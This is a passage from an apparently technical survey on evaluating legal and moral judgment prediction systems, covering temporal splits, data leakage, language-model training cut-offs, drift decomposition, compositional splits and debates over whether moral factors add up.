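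To test whether the judgments helped only because their accounts are slightly longer, at about 2,000 words against 1,800, Medvedeva and colleagues shortened the judgment text to match. The SVM did about as well as before, and they conclude that the ruling affects how the Court words the facts. That may be right, but the judgment also reflects the state's answer and the Court's own inquiries, while the communicated case gives only the applicant's side. Some of the gap could come from this extra evidence, which a lawyer might also have by the time of the hearing. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need both sides' submissions from before the ruling.

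H-BERT's score on judgment text fell from 0.92 in 2019 to 0.56 in 2020, mainly because it recognised only 38% of the violations. There were about 500 test cases each year, so chance can't explain the fall. The researchers compared the length and vocabulary of the judgments, the states involved and the number of cases decided, and looked for changes in the Court's policy, but found no reason. This is the best argument for walk-forward testing in any of these studies, because the same model would have looked excellent if tested only on 2019 and poor if tested only on 2020.

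On the earlier documents, the SVM's accuracy was 68% for 2018, 67% for 2019 and 65% for 2020. Always answering "violation" would have scored 60%, 58% and 67%, so the SVM beat this baseline in the first two years and did worse than it in the third. The researchers had balanced the training set, so the model could not learn from it that violations were more common. They did this by discarding the oldest violations, which made the remaining ones more recent on average than the non-violations. Balancing this way is risky in a temporal test, because a model may learn to treat signs of a recent case as evidence of a violation.

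### Predicting pending cases

*JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a website that runs such a system. Every month, the software downloads new documents from the European Court, trains a model on everything except the latest month, and predicts that month's decisions from the communicated cases. Over two years, it was right 75% of the time. To enlarge the training set, the researchers included facts from the judgments in some cases that the Court had not communicated. This is legitimate, because a model may train on anything that will exist when somebody uses it, and Medvedeva and McBride require information from before the ruling only for the test cases.

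The paper doesn't report how often the Court found a violation in those months, so the 75% is hard to compare with a simple baseline. The test also doesn't measure how accurate the system would be when the Court communicates a complaint, which may be years before the ruling. For a complaint communicated in 2014 and decided in 2019, the system uses a document from 2014 but is trained on all decisions up to the month before the ruling. An applicant who consulted it in 2014 would have a model trained only on decisions up to 2014.

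Testing early forecasts requires the dates of each case's description and verdict. To predict a case described on day $d$, the model may train only on cases decided before $d$. If a court decides within weeks, this differs little from training on all verdicts that came before the test case's own, but here the gap between description and verdict can be several years. In the temporal split by Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling, accuracy was lower on cases two to four years after the end of training than when training and test dates were mixed, so a score for predictions made just before judgment may be too optimistic for an early forecast.

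The cases that reach a verdict are also a selected group. According to Aletras and colleagues, judges rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications in 2015, while the Court delivered 891 judgments on the merits. Someone considering an application mostly needs to know whether the Court will accept it, but the judgments used to train a model include very few cases like those the Court turns away. Splitting the cases by date doesn't correct this, because the later cases passed through the same filter as the earlier ones.

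Medvedeva and McBride think the most dependable test is to record predictions for pending cases and wait for the court to decide them. Because the verdict does not exist yet, nobody can have written the case description with it in mind, and the training set cannot contain later decisions. The drawback is that the European Court could take years to decide.

### Three periods of Ukrainian decisions

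Most temporal tests cover a few fairly quiet years. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) uses a more severe test, with 428,000 civil and commercial decisions from Ukrainian courts divided into three periods: before the war (2008–2013), from the annexation of Crimea to 2021, and from the full-scale invasion to 2026. In the last period, martial law changed court procedure and the time limits for cases. Models had to classify each claim as granted, partly granted or dismissed.

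Ovcharov trained language models on the earliest 80% of decisions in each of the three periods and tested them on the latest 10% of every period. The table shows the macro-F1 of one of these models, XLM-R Base, as a percentage.

| Trained on | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
| 2014–2021 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 48.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |

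The model trained before the war lost 20.3 points when it had to classify decisions from the invasion period. A larger version of it lost 27.2. Ovcharov treats the whole loss as the effect of time, but part of it arises because the recent cases are harder for every model, including one trained on the same period. If $F_{ij}$ is the score of a model trained on period $i$ and tested on period $j$, the loss splits into two parts:

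$$F_{11} - F_{13} = (F_{11} - F_{33}) + (F_{33} - F_{13}).$$

The first bracket is the difference between two models, each tested on cases from its own period, and equals 67.2 − 60.3 = 6.9 points. The second is the difference between two models tested on the same recent cases, and equals 60.3 − 46.9 = 13.4 points. Only the second difference can be due to outdated training data. For the larger version, the two differences are 9.1 and 18.1 points.

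Ovcharov reports that a model trained on the invasion period improves by nine points when it classifies pre-war decisions. It scored only two points higher on those decisions than the model trained before the war, and the other seven points reflect easier cases. The two-point difference is not reliable, because the paper gives two sets of scores for models tested on their own period, and these differ by up to three points.

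A clear asymmetry remains, because training on old cases hurt performance on new ones, but the reverse did no harm. Ovcharov attributes this to law growing mostly by addition. Recent decisions refer to both old and new statutes, while a model trained on pre-war data had no examples involving martial law. Consistent with this, the pre-war model's score fell most on dismissed claims, and the war had created new grounds for dismissal. However, the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the pre-war training set was smaller than the others and dismissals made up a smaller share of it.

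It is unclear whether the loss comes from gradual ageing of the training data or from a sudden break in 2022. XLM-R Base did barely better on the invasion period when trained on 2014–2021 than on 2008–2013, which suggests a break. The larger version gained about ten points from the more recent training data, which suggests that age mattered before the break too. A walk-forward test in yearly steps would distinguish between the two explanations.

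These models were also far from the best available for the task. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 86.5, 83.7 and 69.3 on the three periods when trained on the same period, and it too lost about 28 points between the first and the last. All the models took the facts from the published decision, so the study measures how quickly a classifier of finished decisions goes out of date. A system that predicts pending cases from earlier documents might go out of date faster or slower.

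Retraining in chronological order largely solved the problem for the general-purpose models. After Ovcharov trained them on the three periods in turn, their scores on the invasion period were 16.5 to 19.0 points higher than after training on the first period alone, and they did no worse on pre-war cases. Models trained in reverse order lost 12 to 14 points on the invasion period as they learned the older decisions. Training first on Swiss court decisions raised scores by 3 to 10 points, but the drop in scores from the first period to the last stayed at about 21 points.

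## What a cut-off date does and does not guarantee for moral cases

A later judgment of the European Court decides a new complaint, even if it resembles an earlier one. A later date on a moral case doesn't guarantee that the case is new, because anyone can write another version of an old one. Suppose the panel's organisers wrote the neighbour's request in 2023 and were still writing versions of it in 2025. If they train the system on cases from 2023 and 2024 and test it on cases from 2025, versions of the same request will be in both the training and test sets.

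### Old cases with new dates

The overlap depends on how the organisers scheduled their work. If they completed each family within a single calendar year, splitting by date would keep families together. If they spread the versions over the three years at random, the formula for random splits applies with $t = 1/3$. The chance that a 2025 case has no relative in training would then be $(1/3)^9$, or about 0.005%, so the temporal split would leak about as badly as a random one.

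To prevent this, the organisers can date every case by its seed and remove any 2025 version of an older seed from the test. They shouldn't move these versions into the training set, which is supposed to end in 2024. Alternatively, they can leave them in the test and report accuracy on them separately, since users will send old questions again.

Published datasets can overlap in the same way. *DailyDilemmas* (2024) consists of everyday dilemmas that GPT-4 wrote from actions in Social Chemistry (2020). For example, GPT-4 turned the action of eating food you don't like into a dinner where a friend serves a dish you dislike. If a developer trained on Social Chemistry and tested on DailyDilemmas, the datasets would be four years apart, but the test situations would be based on actions in the training data. The training verdicts wouldn't always apply to the test situations, because DailyDilemmas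 uses actions on which people disagree and GPT-4 added a conflict to each.

*From Leakage to Fidelity* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2027) measures this kind of overlap in forecasts of how widely things spread. It uses records of how people shared tweets, posts on the Chinese network Weibo and products on a shopping site, and of how physics papers gathered citations. In its "Full Temporal" split, a model trains on one time window and predicts further spread in a later one. The paper reports that items overlapped completely between training and test in all four datasets. Between 17.5% and 63.3% of users also overlapped, which was more than under a random split in three of the datasets.

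Peng and colleagues keep the overlap on purpose, because a tweet that spread on Monday may still be spreading on Wednesday, and a real forecaster would know its history. The tweet's growth on Monday doesn't determine its growth on Wednesday, so the model has to answer a new question about the same item, whereas a reworded moral case only requires it to answer the old question again. Developers of moral tests can still follow Peng and colleagues in counting the overlap and publishing it next to the score.

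On the physics papers, splitting by time instead of at random raised CasFlow's prediction error from 1.06 to 2.66, and CasFlow was no longer the best model. Leakage may not explain the whole increase, because the prediction task also changed. The random split follows each paper from its publication, whereas the temporal split includes papers that have been gathering citations for years.

### What the language model has already read

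A cut-off date divides only the data that the developer controls. Suppose the panel's system runs on a language model whose training text extends to June 2025. The developer can withhold every verdict from 2025, but the model's training text may still include any case that was public by June, along with people's arguments about it.

Let $c_{\text{panel}}$ be the date of the last verdict the developer trains on, and $c_{\text{model}}$ the date of the last text used in any stage of the language model's training. If a test case became public on day $d$, the developer can rule out exposure only if

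$$d > \max(c_{\text{panel}},\, c_{\text{model}}).$$

A model's training cut-off date is often uncertain, because its makers may describe the training data only roughly and may add newer text in later rounds of training. The date of a fixed version is a safe limit, since that version can't have learned from anything written later. The exception is a system that searches the web while answering, which can look up a new case and the debate about it. A test set also loses its protection as newer models train on text from after its publication. If the organisers never publish their cases, the model can't have read them, but it may have read similar ones.

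Research on other kinds of data shows how this can affect conclusions. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained models on school portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts up to a given period and tested them on later ones. Models that used frozen pretrained encoders, which other researchers had trained on large collections of images or text, lost accuracy more gradually than models trained only on the dated material. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to coarser and more stable representations. Another possible reason is that the encoders' training data included later material. The portraits run from 1905 to 2013, so a classifier trained on portraits from the first half of the twentieth century may use an encoder trained on modern photographs from the web.

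For moral verdicts, the main worry is the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", because its posts and rulings are public and language models train on large amounts of Reddit text. To reduce the effect of memorisation, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to retell each dilemma without the forum's phrases and structure. The researchers then asked the same model three times whether the retelling came from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% of posts for which none of the three answers was yes. This removes the forum's style, but a model may still recall the conflict and how readers judged it. Keeping so few posts probably also makes the set unrepresentative of the forum's usual disputes.

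A more direct precaution is to use posts written after the model's training data ends. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, collected 3,272 posts from January to March 2025 and chose their main models so that the posts were probably too recent to be in the training data. Their version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is dated 19 February 2025, so it can't have been trained on posts from the last 40 days of that period. Their version of GPT-4.1 is dated 14 April, after the last post, so we can't tell from the date alone whether it was trained on any of them.

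When each model worked alone, GPT-4.1 chose "not the asshole" for 75% to 77% of the 1,000 posts on which readers disagreed most, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 51% to 53%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash for 26% to 27%. Models that had memorized the forum's rulings would presumably have differed less. This is only weak evidence that the posts were absent from the training data, since models might differ just as much on disputed posts they had been trained on.

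In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), the same researchers used a language model to edit 2,939 posts from those three months. Small edits, such as a different location or an extra irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of four models' verdicts. This is within the range of ordinary inconsistency, since the models gave a different verdict on 4% to 13% of posts when asked again. Retelling the post from another point of view, without the forum's language, changed 24.3% of verdicts.

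Rewriting a post can change a model's verdict even if the model has probably never read the post. If a model agrees with the forum less often after a rewrite, it may no longer be recalling a memorized verdict, or it may just be reacting to the new style. A researcher could separate the two by rewriting old and recent posts in the same way. If the model had been recalling verdicts, its agreement would fall more on the old posts.

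In both studies, the dates are a precaution against exposure, not a way to measure it. Researchers could measure it by comparing two models whose training text ends at different times. Suppose the text for model 1 ends in December 2024 and the text for model 2 in December 2025. Cases published in 2025 could be familiar only to model 2, and cases from 2026 to neither. The effect of exposure is then roughly

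$$E = \big(A_2^{2025} - A_1^{2025}\big) - \big(A_2^{2026} - A_1^{2026}\big),$$

where $A_2^{2025}$ is model 2's accuracy on the 2025 cases, and so on. If model 2 leads by nine points on the 2025 cases and by four on the 2026 cases, exposure accounts for about five. The second bracket removes model 2's general superiority, provided that it is equally large in both years. Some of the five points might come from knowing about the events of 2025 without having read the cases. They would still make the test too easy, because a deployed model won't know next year's events.

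### Changed situations, changed verdicts and changed proportions

Even without exposure or overlap, accuracy can fall over time because of new situations, changed verdicts on old situations, or a different mix of familiar requests. Holzinger and Colletti note that different forms of change rarely occur alone. Their grid of scores by training and test period shows when performance falls, as does Ovcharov's comparison of three periods. The organisers also need to collect fresh verdicts on old cases to find out why it falls.

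Suppose the panel rules on a set of cases in 2023, and the developer trains the system on most of them and holds out 240. In 2025, the organisers bring back the same panel to judge the 240 held-out cases again, mixed with new cases and shown without dates. The system stays the same throughout. The following results are invented.

| Cases | Verdicts from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out 2023 cases | 2023 | 90% |
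| Held-out 2023 cases | 2025 | 86% |
| Held-out 2023 cases, weighted to the 2025 mix | 2025 | 80% |
| 2025 cases | 2025 | 74% |

The first two rows use the same cases, so the four-point drop between them comes from changed verdicts. The next drop comes from changed proportions. In 2023, 80% of the requests came from private individuals and 20% from companies. Judged by the new verdicts, the system is right on 90% of the private requests and 70% of the company requests, which gives 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86%. By 2025 the two kinds are equally common, which gives 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 70 = 80%. The last six-point drop comes from changed situations, because the new requests are harder for the system than old requests of the same kind. This drop also includes the effect of any kind of request that didn't exist in 2023, since there is no old accuracy to weight.

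Retraining on new verdicts for the old cases would address the four points. The developer would need verdicts on the new situations to recover the last six points. The change in proportions requires a different response, because the system was always bad at requests from companies and now receives more of them.

People also change their answers without changing their minds. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) asked participants to judge the same acts three times, 6 to 8 days apart, in dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. The organisers could measure the panel's inconsistency in the same way before they interpret changes over two years. If 5% of verdicts change within a week and 9% within two years, much of the longer-term change may be inconsistency. Members might remember their answers after a week, which would make the 5% an underestimate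 of their inconsistency.

The direction of the changes also helps distinguish inconsistency from a shift in values. Inconsistency should move about as many verdicts from "disclose" to "withhold" as the other way, but with a growing concern for privacy, most of the changed verdicts would move to "withhold". Opposite changes in different kinds of case could cancel out, so the organisers should count the changes separately for each kind.

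With 240 cases, the four-point drop is barely distinguishable from chance. If 22 verdicts (9%) change and only two verdicts are possible, the system must match either the old or the new verdict in each of those cases. If it matches the old verdict in 16 and the new one in six, its score falls by ten cases, or about four points. If inconsistency caused all the changes, the expected loss would be zero, with a standard deviation of √22, or 4.7 cases. A loss of ten is only about two standard deviations, so the organisers need to repeat several hundred cases, preferably from many families.

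The comparison also assumes that the panel is the same. If half the members have left, their replacements may have different opinions. The organisers can check for this by comparing only the votes of members who took part both times. A harder problem is that members judge an old description with current knowledge. If a new website has made most home addresses easy to find, members may become more willing to disclose one even though their values haven't changed. The organisers would notice this only if they asked members for their reasons.

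### Moral cases with usable dates

A moral case can have three dates: when the situation arose, when someone described it, and when someone judged it. Courts record all three reasonably well, but most moral datasets record at best when the annotators gave their verdicts. If the panel judged all 1,200 cases over the same few weekends, splitting them by when the situations arose could reveal changes in the situations but not in opinions, because all the verdicts date from the same period.

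The Reddit forum is the largest obvious source of dated moral verdicts. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) draws on posts from 2013 to April 2020, and the forum is still active. According to *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022), every post and comment has a posting time. After 18 hours, a program gives the post an official verdict, taken from the comment with the highest score. The verdict therefore comes less than a day after the description, but the situation may be much older, since someone can ask today about a wedding from ten years ago.

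Posters can also add details after the verdict, so the text may contain later information, as the European Court's statements of facts do. Sachdeva and van Nuenen removed any passage marked as an edit or update, and *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), which builds a set of dilemmas partly from this forum, excludes edited posts entirely. Neither measure catches changes that the poster didn't mark.

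Selection is a bigger problem for temporal tests because its effects can look like change over time. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) counted 1.26 million verdicts, of which 57% were "not the asshole" and 30% "you're the asshole". Posts typically get higher scores when readers judge the poster not at fault. If a developer trained on popular posts from 2019 and tested on all posts from 2025, the share of posters judged not at fault would probably fall even if nobody's opinion had changed. Testing only on the most disputed posts, as Sachdeva and van Nuenen did for other reasons, would also lower accuracy if the training posts were ordinary.

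Some posts are missing from the collections. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* reports that the forum gets hundreds of posts a day or more, but the 3,272 that Sachdeva and van Nuenen collected over 90 days come to about 36 a day. They excluded very short, deleted or removed posts. If people whom readers condemn delete their posts more often, the contents of older collections will depend on how soon after posting the researchers gathered them. The readers also change over time, so similar posts may get different rulings because different people judged them. Researchers can reduce these problems by using the same selection rules in every period and asking one panel to judge a sample from each.

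Moral cases from radio programmes can be dated and are less likely to be in a model's training data. For *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) transcribed a Danish programme, on air since 2003, in which guests, usually three, advise listeners on personal dilemmas. They obtained 3,023 dilemmas from 347 episodes with release dates. The discussions had existed mostly as audio, but the researchers have published the dataset, so later models may train on it.

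Kostiuk and colleagues acknowledge that the programme's editors may prefer entertaining dilemmas and that its guests may avoid controversial opinions on air. The researchers also discarded episodes without a list of dilemmas, most of them old, which leaves fewer early cases to train on. The guests change too, though the format doesn't. They seldom give a single verdict. The average dilemma has nearly seven recommended solutions and more than one that the guests advised against, and a developer would have to reduce these to something a system can predict.

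Newspaper advice columns also print a dilemma and an answer on a known date. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* uses twenty dilemmas from the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist", with replies by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Twenty dilemmas are too few for a temporal split, and one columnist's views are a poor substitute for a panel's.

Organisers can avoid some of this selection by collecting cases themselves. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* supplemented its analysis of the forum with a survey, because the forum's users and rules might favour certain kinds of dilemma. The survey asked 510 people, sampled to match the US census, to describe an experience that had made them worry whether they were in the wrong, and a second group evaluated the descriptions. The panel's organisers could run such a survey every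 year and also ask when each event happened. They should ask only about the past twelve months, in the same words each year, because people will remember recent and upsetting events best.

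## Compositional splits: new combinations of familiar factors

In a compositional split, the organisers hold out chosen combinations of factors while keeping each factor about equally common in training and test. They therefore control which factors occur together in the test cases, which they don't when they hold out a family or a year. Suppose the training data includes requests with a threat and requests with a refusal of consent, but none with both. The system's verdicts on requests with both then show how it handles a conflict that its training data has no examples of the panel resolving.

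### Atoms and compounds

The usual measure for such splits comes from research on language. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced CFQ, a set of 239,357 English questions, each paired with a database query that retrieves the answer. A system has to translate the question into the query. A program generated the questions from 443 rules and recorded which rules it used for each. The individual rules are the "atoms" and their combinations are the "compounds". In a simplified example, a system trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and is tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?"

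Suppose item $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the training set and $q_k$ of the test set. The Chernoff coefficient measures how similar the two sets are:

$$C_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}.$$

It is 1 if all the shares are equal and 0 if no item occurs on both sides. Keysers and colleagues apply it once to atoms and once to compounds, and subtract the result from 1:

$$D_A = 1 - C_{0.5}(\text{atoms}), \qquad D_C = 1 - C_{0.1}(\text{compounds}).$$

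Because the exponent for compounds is lower, whether a compound occurs in training at all matters more than how often it occurs. A compound that makes up 40% of the test set and 1% of training adds 0.28 to the sum, compared with 0.40 if it also made up 40% of training. With an exponent of 0.5, the same 40% and 1% shares would add 0.06.

The best split for testing generalisation has the highest possible compound divergence $D_C$ with an atom divergence $D_A$ of at most 0.02. To find one, Keysers and colleagues started with two empty sets and added one question at a time to one of them, choosing the question that kept both divergences closest to their targets. They sometimes removed a question they had added. They left half the questions out of the split because this made it easier to reach a high compound divergence with a large training set.

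They trained three neural networks of the time on about 96,000 questions. On a random split, the networks translated 97% to 99% of the test questions correctly. On the splits with the highest compound divergence, about 0.7, the networks got 15% to 19% right. Across splits of intermediate difficulty, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy. According to *-CFQ* (2020), a follow-up paper, accuracy also fell as divergence rose for networks designed to handle new combinations.

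These scores are now of historical interest because the three networks learned the task from scratch, without first training on large amounts of other text as today's language models do. Keysers and colleagues named such pretraining as a promising remedy. Their comparison of splits is still useful because it shows that holding out whole groups doesn't guarantee that the test contains new combinations. A grouped split, which kept all questions of the same pattern on one side, had a compound divergence below 0.01, almost the same as a random split.

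### Threats and refusals in the panel's cases

Suppose the panel judged 75 cases of each of the 16 combinations. To make a compositional split, the organisers hold out the 300 cases from the four combinations in which harm is threatened and consent is refused, and use the other 900 for training.

This disturbs two of the four factors. Every test case has a threat, but only 300 of the 900 training cases do, so the share is 100% on one side and 33% on the other. The same is true of refusals. Duty of care and public information are still present in half the cases on each side. If the atoms are the eight possible factor values (threat, no threat and so on), the atom divergence is

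$$D_A = 1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}} + 1 + 1\right) \approx 0.21,$$

ten times the limit for CFQ. A low score could then mean that the system isn't used to so many threats.

The organisers can correct this by adding test cases that have neither factor. The table compares the original split with two ways of adding them. Its last column treats the 16 full combinations as the compounds.

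| Split | Training cases | Test cases | $D_A$ | $D_C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 threat only, 300 refusal only, 300 neither | 300 both | 0.21 | 1 |
| Some "neither" cases in the test | 300 threat only, 300 refusal only, 150 neither | 100 both, 150 neither | 0 | 0.46 |
| All "neither" cases in the test | 300 threat only, 300 refusal only | 300 both, 300 neither | 0 | 1 |

In the second split, threats and refusals each occur in 40% of cases in both the training and test sets. But 60% of the test cases have familiar combinations, so the organisers should separately report accuracy on the 100 cases that have both a threat and a refusal. They also have to set aside 200 of their 1,200 cases.

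The third split would be a bad test, even though it is the best by the two divergences. Every training case has either a threat or a refusal, but not both, so the rules "disclose if there is a threat" and "disclose unless consent was refused" give the same verdict on all of them. The rules disagree on every test case. Both fit the training verdicts equally well, so a system's test score would depend on which one it happened to learn.

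Even in the second split, errors on the 100 test cases don't prove that the new combination caused them, because conflicts between factors may be hard even for a system trained on many of them. To check, the organisers can replace 100 training cases with 100 of the cases they set aside, train a second system and test it on the same 100 test cases. The difference in accuracy between the two systems estimates the effect of never having seen the combination. Four factors make six pairs, so the organisers should repeat the test for the other five before drawing conclusions about new combinations in general.

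A model can more easily be right for the wrong reason when there are only two possible verdicts. *Improving Compositional Generalization in Classification Tasks via Structure Annotations* (2021) turned CFQ into a yes-or-no task about whether a query fits a question. The researchers took wrong queries from the output of trained models, because otherwise the task would be too easy and probably wouldn't require generalising to new combinations. Similarly, if the panel ordered disclosure in 80 of the 100 cases with both factors, a model that always chose disclosure would score 80% on them, so the organisers should again report accuracy on the minority verdicts separately.

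Keysers and colleagues advise choosing the system's settings using a random split or part of the training set, because a validation set with the same held-out combinations as the test would reveal what kind of novelty the test contains. The panel's developer should therefore validate on cases without the threat-and-refusal combination.

A compositional split also divides families between training and test. The neighbour's request goes into the test set because it has both factors, but a version in which the tenant never refused consent may be in training. The system could copy that version's verdict and often be right.

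### What verdicts on single factors leave open

A new sentence usually has a definite meaning if its words and grammar are familiar. Keysers and colleagues ensured this in CFQ by writing rules that work the same way in every context and largely avoiding ambiguous questions. The correct query for a new question therefore follows from rules that the training examples illustrate. Verdicts on one case with a threat and another with a refusal don't determine the verdict on a case with both in the same way.

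Suppose that the panel decides by adding up weights. It starts from a constant $b$, adds $w_H$ if there is a threat and $w_R$ if consent was refused, and discloses if the total is positive. It has withheld information when neither factor was present, disclosed it for a threat alone and withheld it for a refusal alone. Two sets of weights that fit these rulings are:

| | $b$ | $w_H$ | $w_R$ | Neither | Threat only | Refusal only | Both |
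|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Second set | −1 | 3 | −3 | −1 | 2 | −4 | −1 |

The first set favours disclosure when both factors are present, and the second favours withholding. No number of further verdicts on cases with only a threat or only a refusal would rule out either set.

Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) give a real example in *NORMBANK*, a collection of 155,000 social norms. It is typically okay for a waiter to drink soda, and okay to drink soda while working, but not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working. They call such norms "non-compositional". Additive weights could produce this pattern if each condition counted slightly against drinking soda and only the two together were enough to make it unacceptable. But other weights that fit the first two judgments would make the combination acceptable, so someone who knew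 only those judgments couldn't derive the third.

The other factors do little to settle the held-out cases. A case is settled if an earlier ruling applies to it with at least equal force. A request with both a threat and a refusal is therefore settled for disclosure only if the panel ordered disclosure despite a refusal in a similar case without a threat. It is settled for withholding only if the panel withheld information despite a threat when nobody had refused. Suppose that, without a threat, the panel overrode a refusal only when the asker had a duty of care and the information was already public, and that it always disclosed when there was a threat and no refusal. Then, of the four held-out combinations, only the one with both a duty of care and public information is settled, and the other three are open.

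A system that fails on the open combinations may have learned everything the training rulings contained. To check, the organisers can give those rulings to people outside the panel and ask them to predict the rulings on the held-out cases. If they do no better than the system, the test probably requires information that the training rulings don't provide. The organisers could also train the system several times from different random starting points. If the trained versions agree on the familiar combinations but disagree on the new ones, the training cases don't determine the answer for that kind of system.

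Collecting votes instead of yes-or-no verdicts would supply some of the missing information. Suppose 40% of members vote to disclose when neither factor is present, 90% for a threat alone and 10% for a refusal alone. In odds, these are 2 to 3, 9 to 1 and 1 to 9, so a refusal divides the odds of disclosure by six when there is no threat. If it has the same effect when there is a threat, the odds for the unseen combination are 1.5 to 1, so 60% would vote to disclose. The calculation gives a definite answer only under that assumption.

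### Whether factors add up

In *The additive fallacy*, the philosopher Shelly Kagan (1988) attacked that assumption by criticizing arguments that compare two cases alike in every respect but one. In the best-known example, by James Rachels, two men each set out to drown a cousin. One drowns him, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Most readers think the second man is no better than the first, and Rachels concluded that the distinction between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in euthanasia either. As Brown (2020) explains in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Kagan objected that such arguments rest on the unstated assumption that a factor contributes the same amount in every case.

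If Kagan is right, the organisers can't measure the effect of a refusal in cases without a threat and subtract it in cases with one. Members might think that a threat to the tenant's life makes her earlier refusal irrelevant, and then support for disclosure would stay at 90%. Or they might think that a tenant who knew about the man at the door and still refused made a decision they should respect, and then support could fall far below 60%.

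Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, argues that weighted sums can't represent two ordinary patterns. In one, an act is permissible only if both of two factors are present, and in the other, either factor is enough. In the model he criticises, a factor counts as 1 if present and −1 if absent, and the sign of the weighted sum determines whether the act is permissible. When exactly one factor is present, the sum is either $w_1 - w_2$ or $w_2 - w_1$. These have opposite signs unless they are zero, so the two cases can get the same verdict only if both sums are zero. The model then needs a rule for ties, and any such rule will fit one pattern and fail on the other.

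Keeling argues that no plausible modification saves the additive account of reasons. But a developer who only wants to predict verdicts can simply add a constant to the sum, as in the panel's weights above. The model can then fit either pattern, and the developer doesn't have to explain what reason the constant represents.

A constant doesn't help with another pattern Keeling discusses, based on Horty's example of an afternoon run. Heat and rain are each a reason not to run, but rain makes the heat less onerous. Suppose one should run if it is both hot and rainy or neither, but not if it is only one of these. The totals for the first two cases are $b + w_1 + w_2$ and $b - w_1 - w_2$. Both must be positive, so their average, $b$, must be too. The totals for heat alone and rain alone must both be negative, but their average is also $b$, so no choice of weights works.

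Defenders of additivity can reply that heat and rain are the wrong factors, because they count against running only by causing discomfort. Similarly, the organisers could replace "serious harm threatened" and "refused consent" with a single factor such as "disclosure is in the tenant's interest, as she sees it". But to code this factor, someone would have to weigh the threat against the refusal in each case, so the system would no longer be tested on the hardest part of the judgment.

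Brown instead replies that only a naive version of additivity is a fallacy. His example is the Kant-inspired view that happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if she is vicious. Adding a value for happiness to a value for virtue can't give this result. Brown shows that this sort of sum counts some parts twice. He also shows that, after correcting for the overlap, one can find parts whose values add up to almost any set of overall judgments, including the Kantian one. These parts are propositions such as "she is happy or she is not virtuous".

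This answers the philosophical charge but doesn't help a system judge a new combination. Brown's scheme has as many basic parts as complete situations, so the panel's 16 combinations require 16 parts. The values of those parts can be set to reproduce any 16 verdicts, so knowing 12 verdicts places no constraint on the other four. To predict the held-out verdicts, a system needs a description with far fewer parts than combinations, and whether one exists depends on how the panel judges.

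### Tests on factor-coded judgments

The largest body of evidence on how people combine factors comes from the Moral Machine, a website that collected about forty million decisions from visitors about whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't avoid killing someone. Each dilemma combines coded elements, including twenty kinds of character (a girl, a female doctor, a dog) and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. These data would suit a compositional split very well, but the main models fitted to them weren't tested on one.

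Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, describe each character by features such as "old" or "female" and assume that people add up weights for these features. They trained the model on each respondent's first eight decisions and tested it on the other five. The website that collected the decisions combined characters at random, so many test dilemmas had exact line-ups that had not appeared in training. But the researchers didn't deliberately keep any pair of features out of training. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) learns a model of each voter's preferences from the same data, merges the models and applies a voting rule. Merging many people's preferences is a separate problem from predicting their verdicts on unseen combinations.

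Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used 15 million decisions about pedestrians. In each of five splits, they trained their models on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. The procedure they describe doesn't reserve any combinations of factors for the test. An additive model with a value for each character and penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally predicted 75.6% of decisions. A neural network that could learn any interaction between these elements predicted 76.8%, which shows that a weighted sum misses some of what predicts people's decisions.

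The gap was only 1.2 points, but the additive model's errors were concentrated in particular combinations. When a car was heading for a human who was crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal that was crossing legally, most people chose to swerve. The model often predicted the opposite, because its two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between human and animal. In the dilemma where it disagreed most with the network, it predicted that 70% of people would let the human die, but only 30% did. It made these errors even though such dilemmas were in its training data. A test of one such combination could therefore give a very different score from the overall average.

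Agrawal and colleagues closed the gap by adding principles, such as a preference for humans over animals, and then terms for combinations of two and three elements. One of these combinations involved children who cross illegally. When people chose between an old woman and a girl, adding an adult woman to each side made little difference unless the girl's side was crossing illegally. In that case, people penalised the girl's side more if it included an adult. The researchers suggest that people don't hold children fully responsible for breaking the law. In a new experiment, they predicted a difference in four comparisons and no difference in eight others, and the results matched their predictions in three of the four and seven of the eight.

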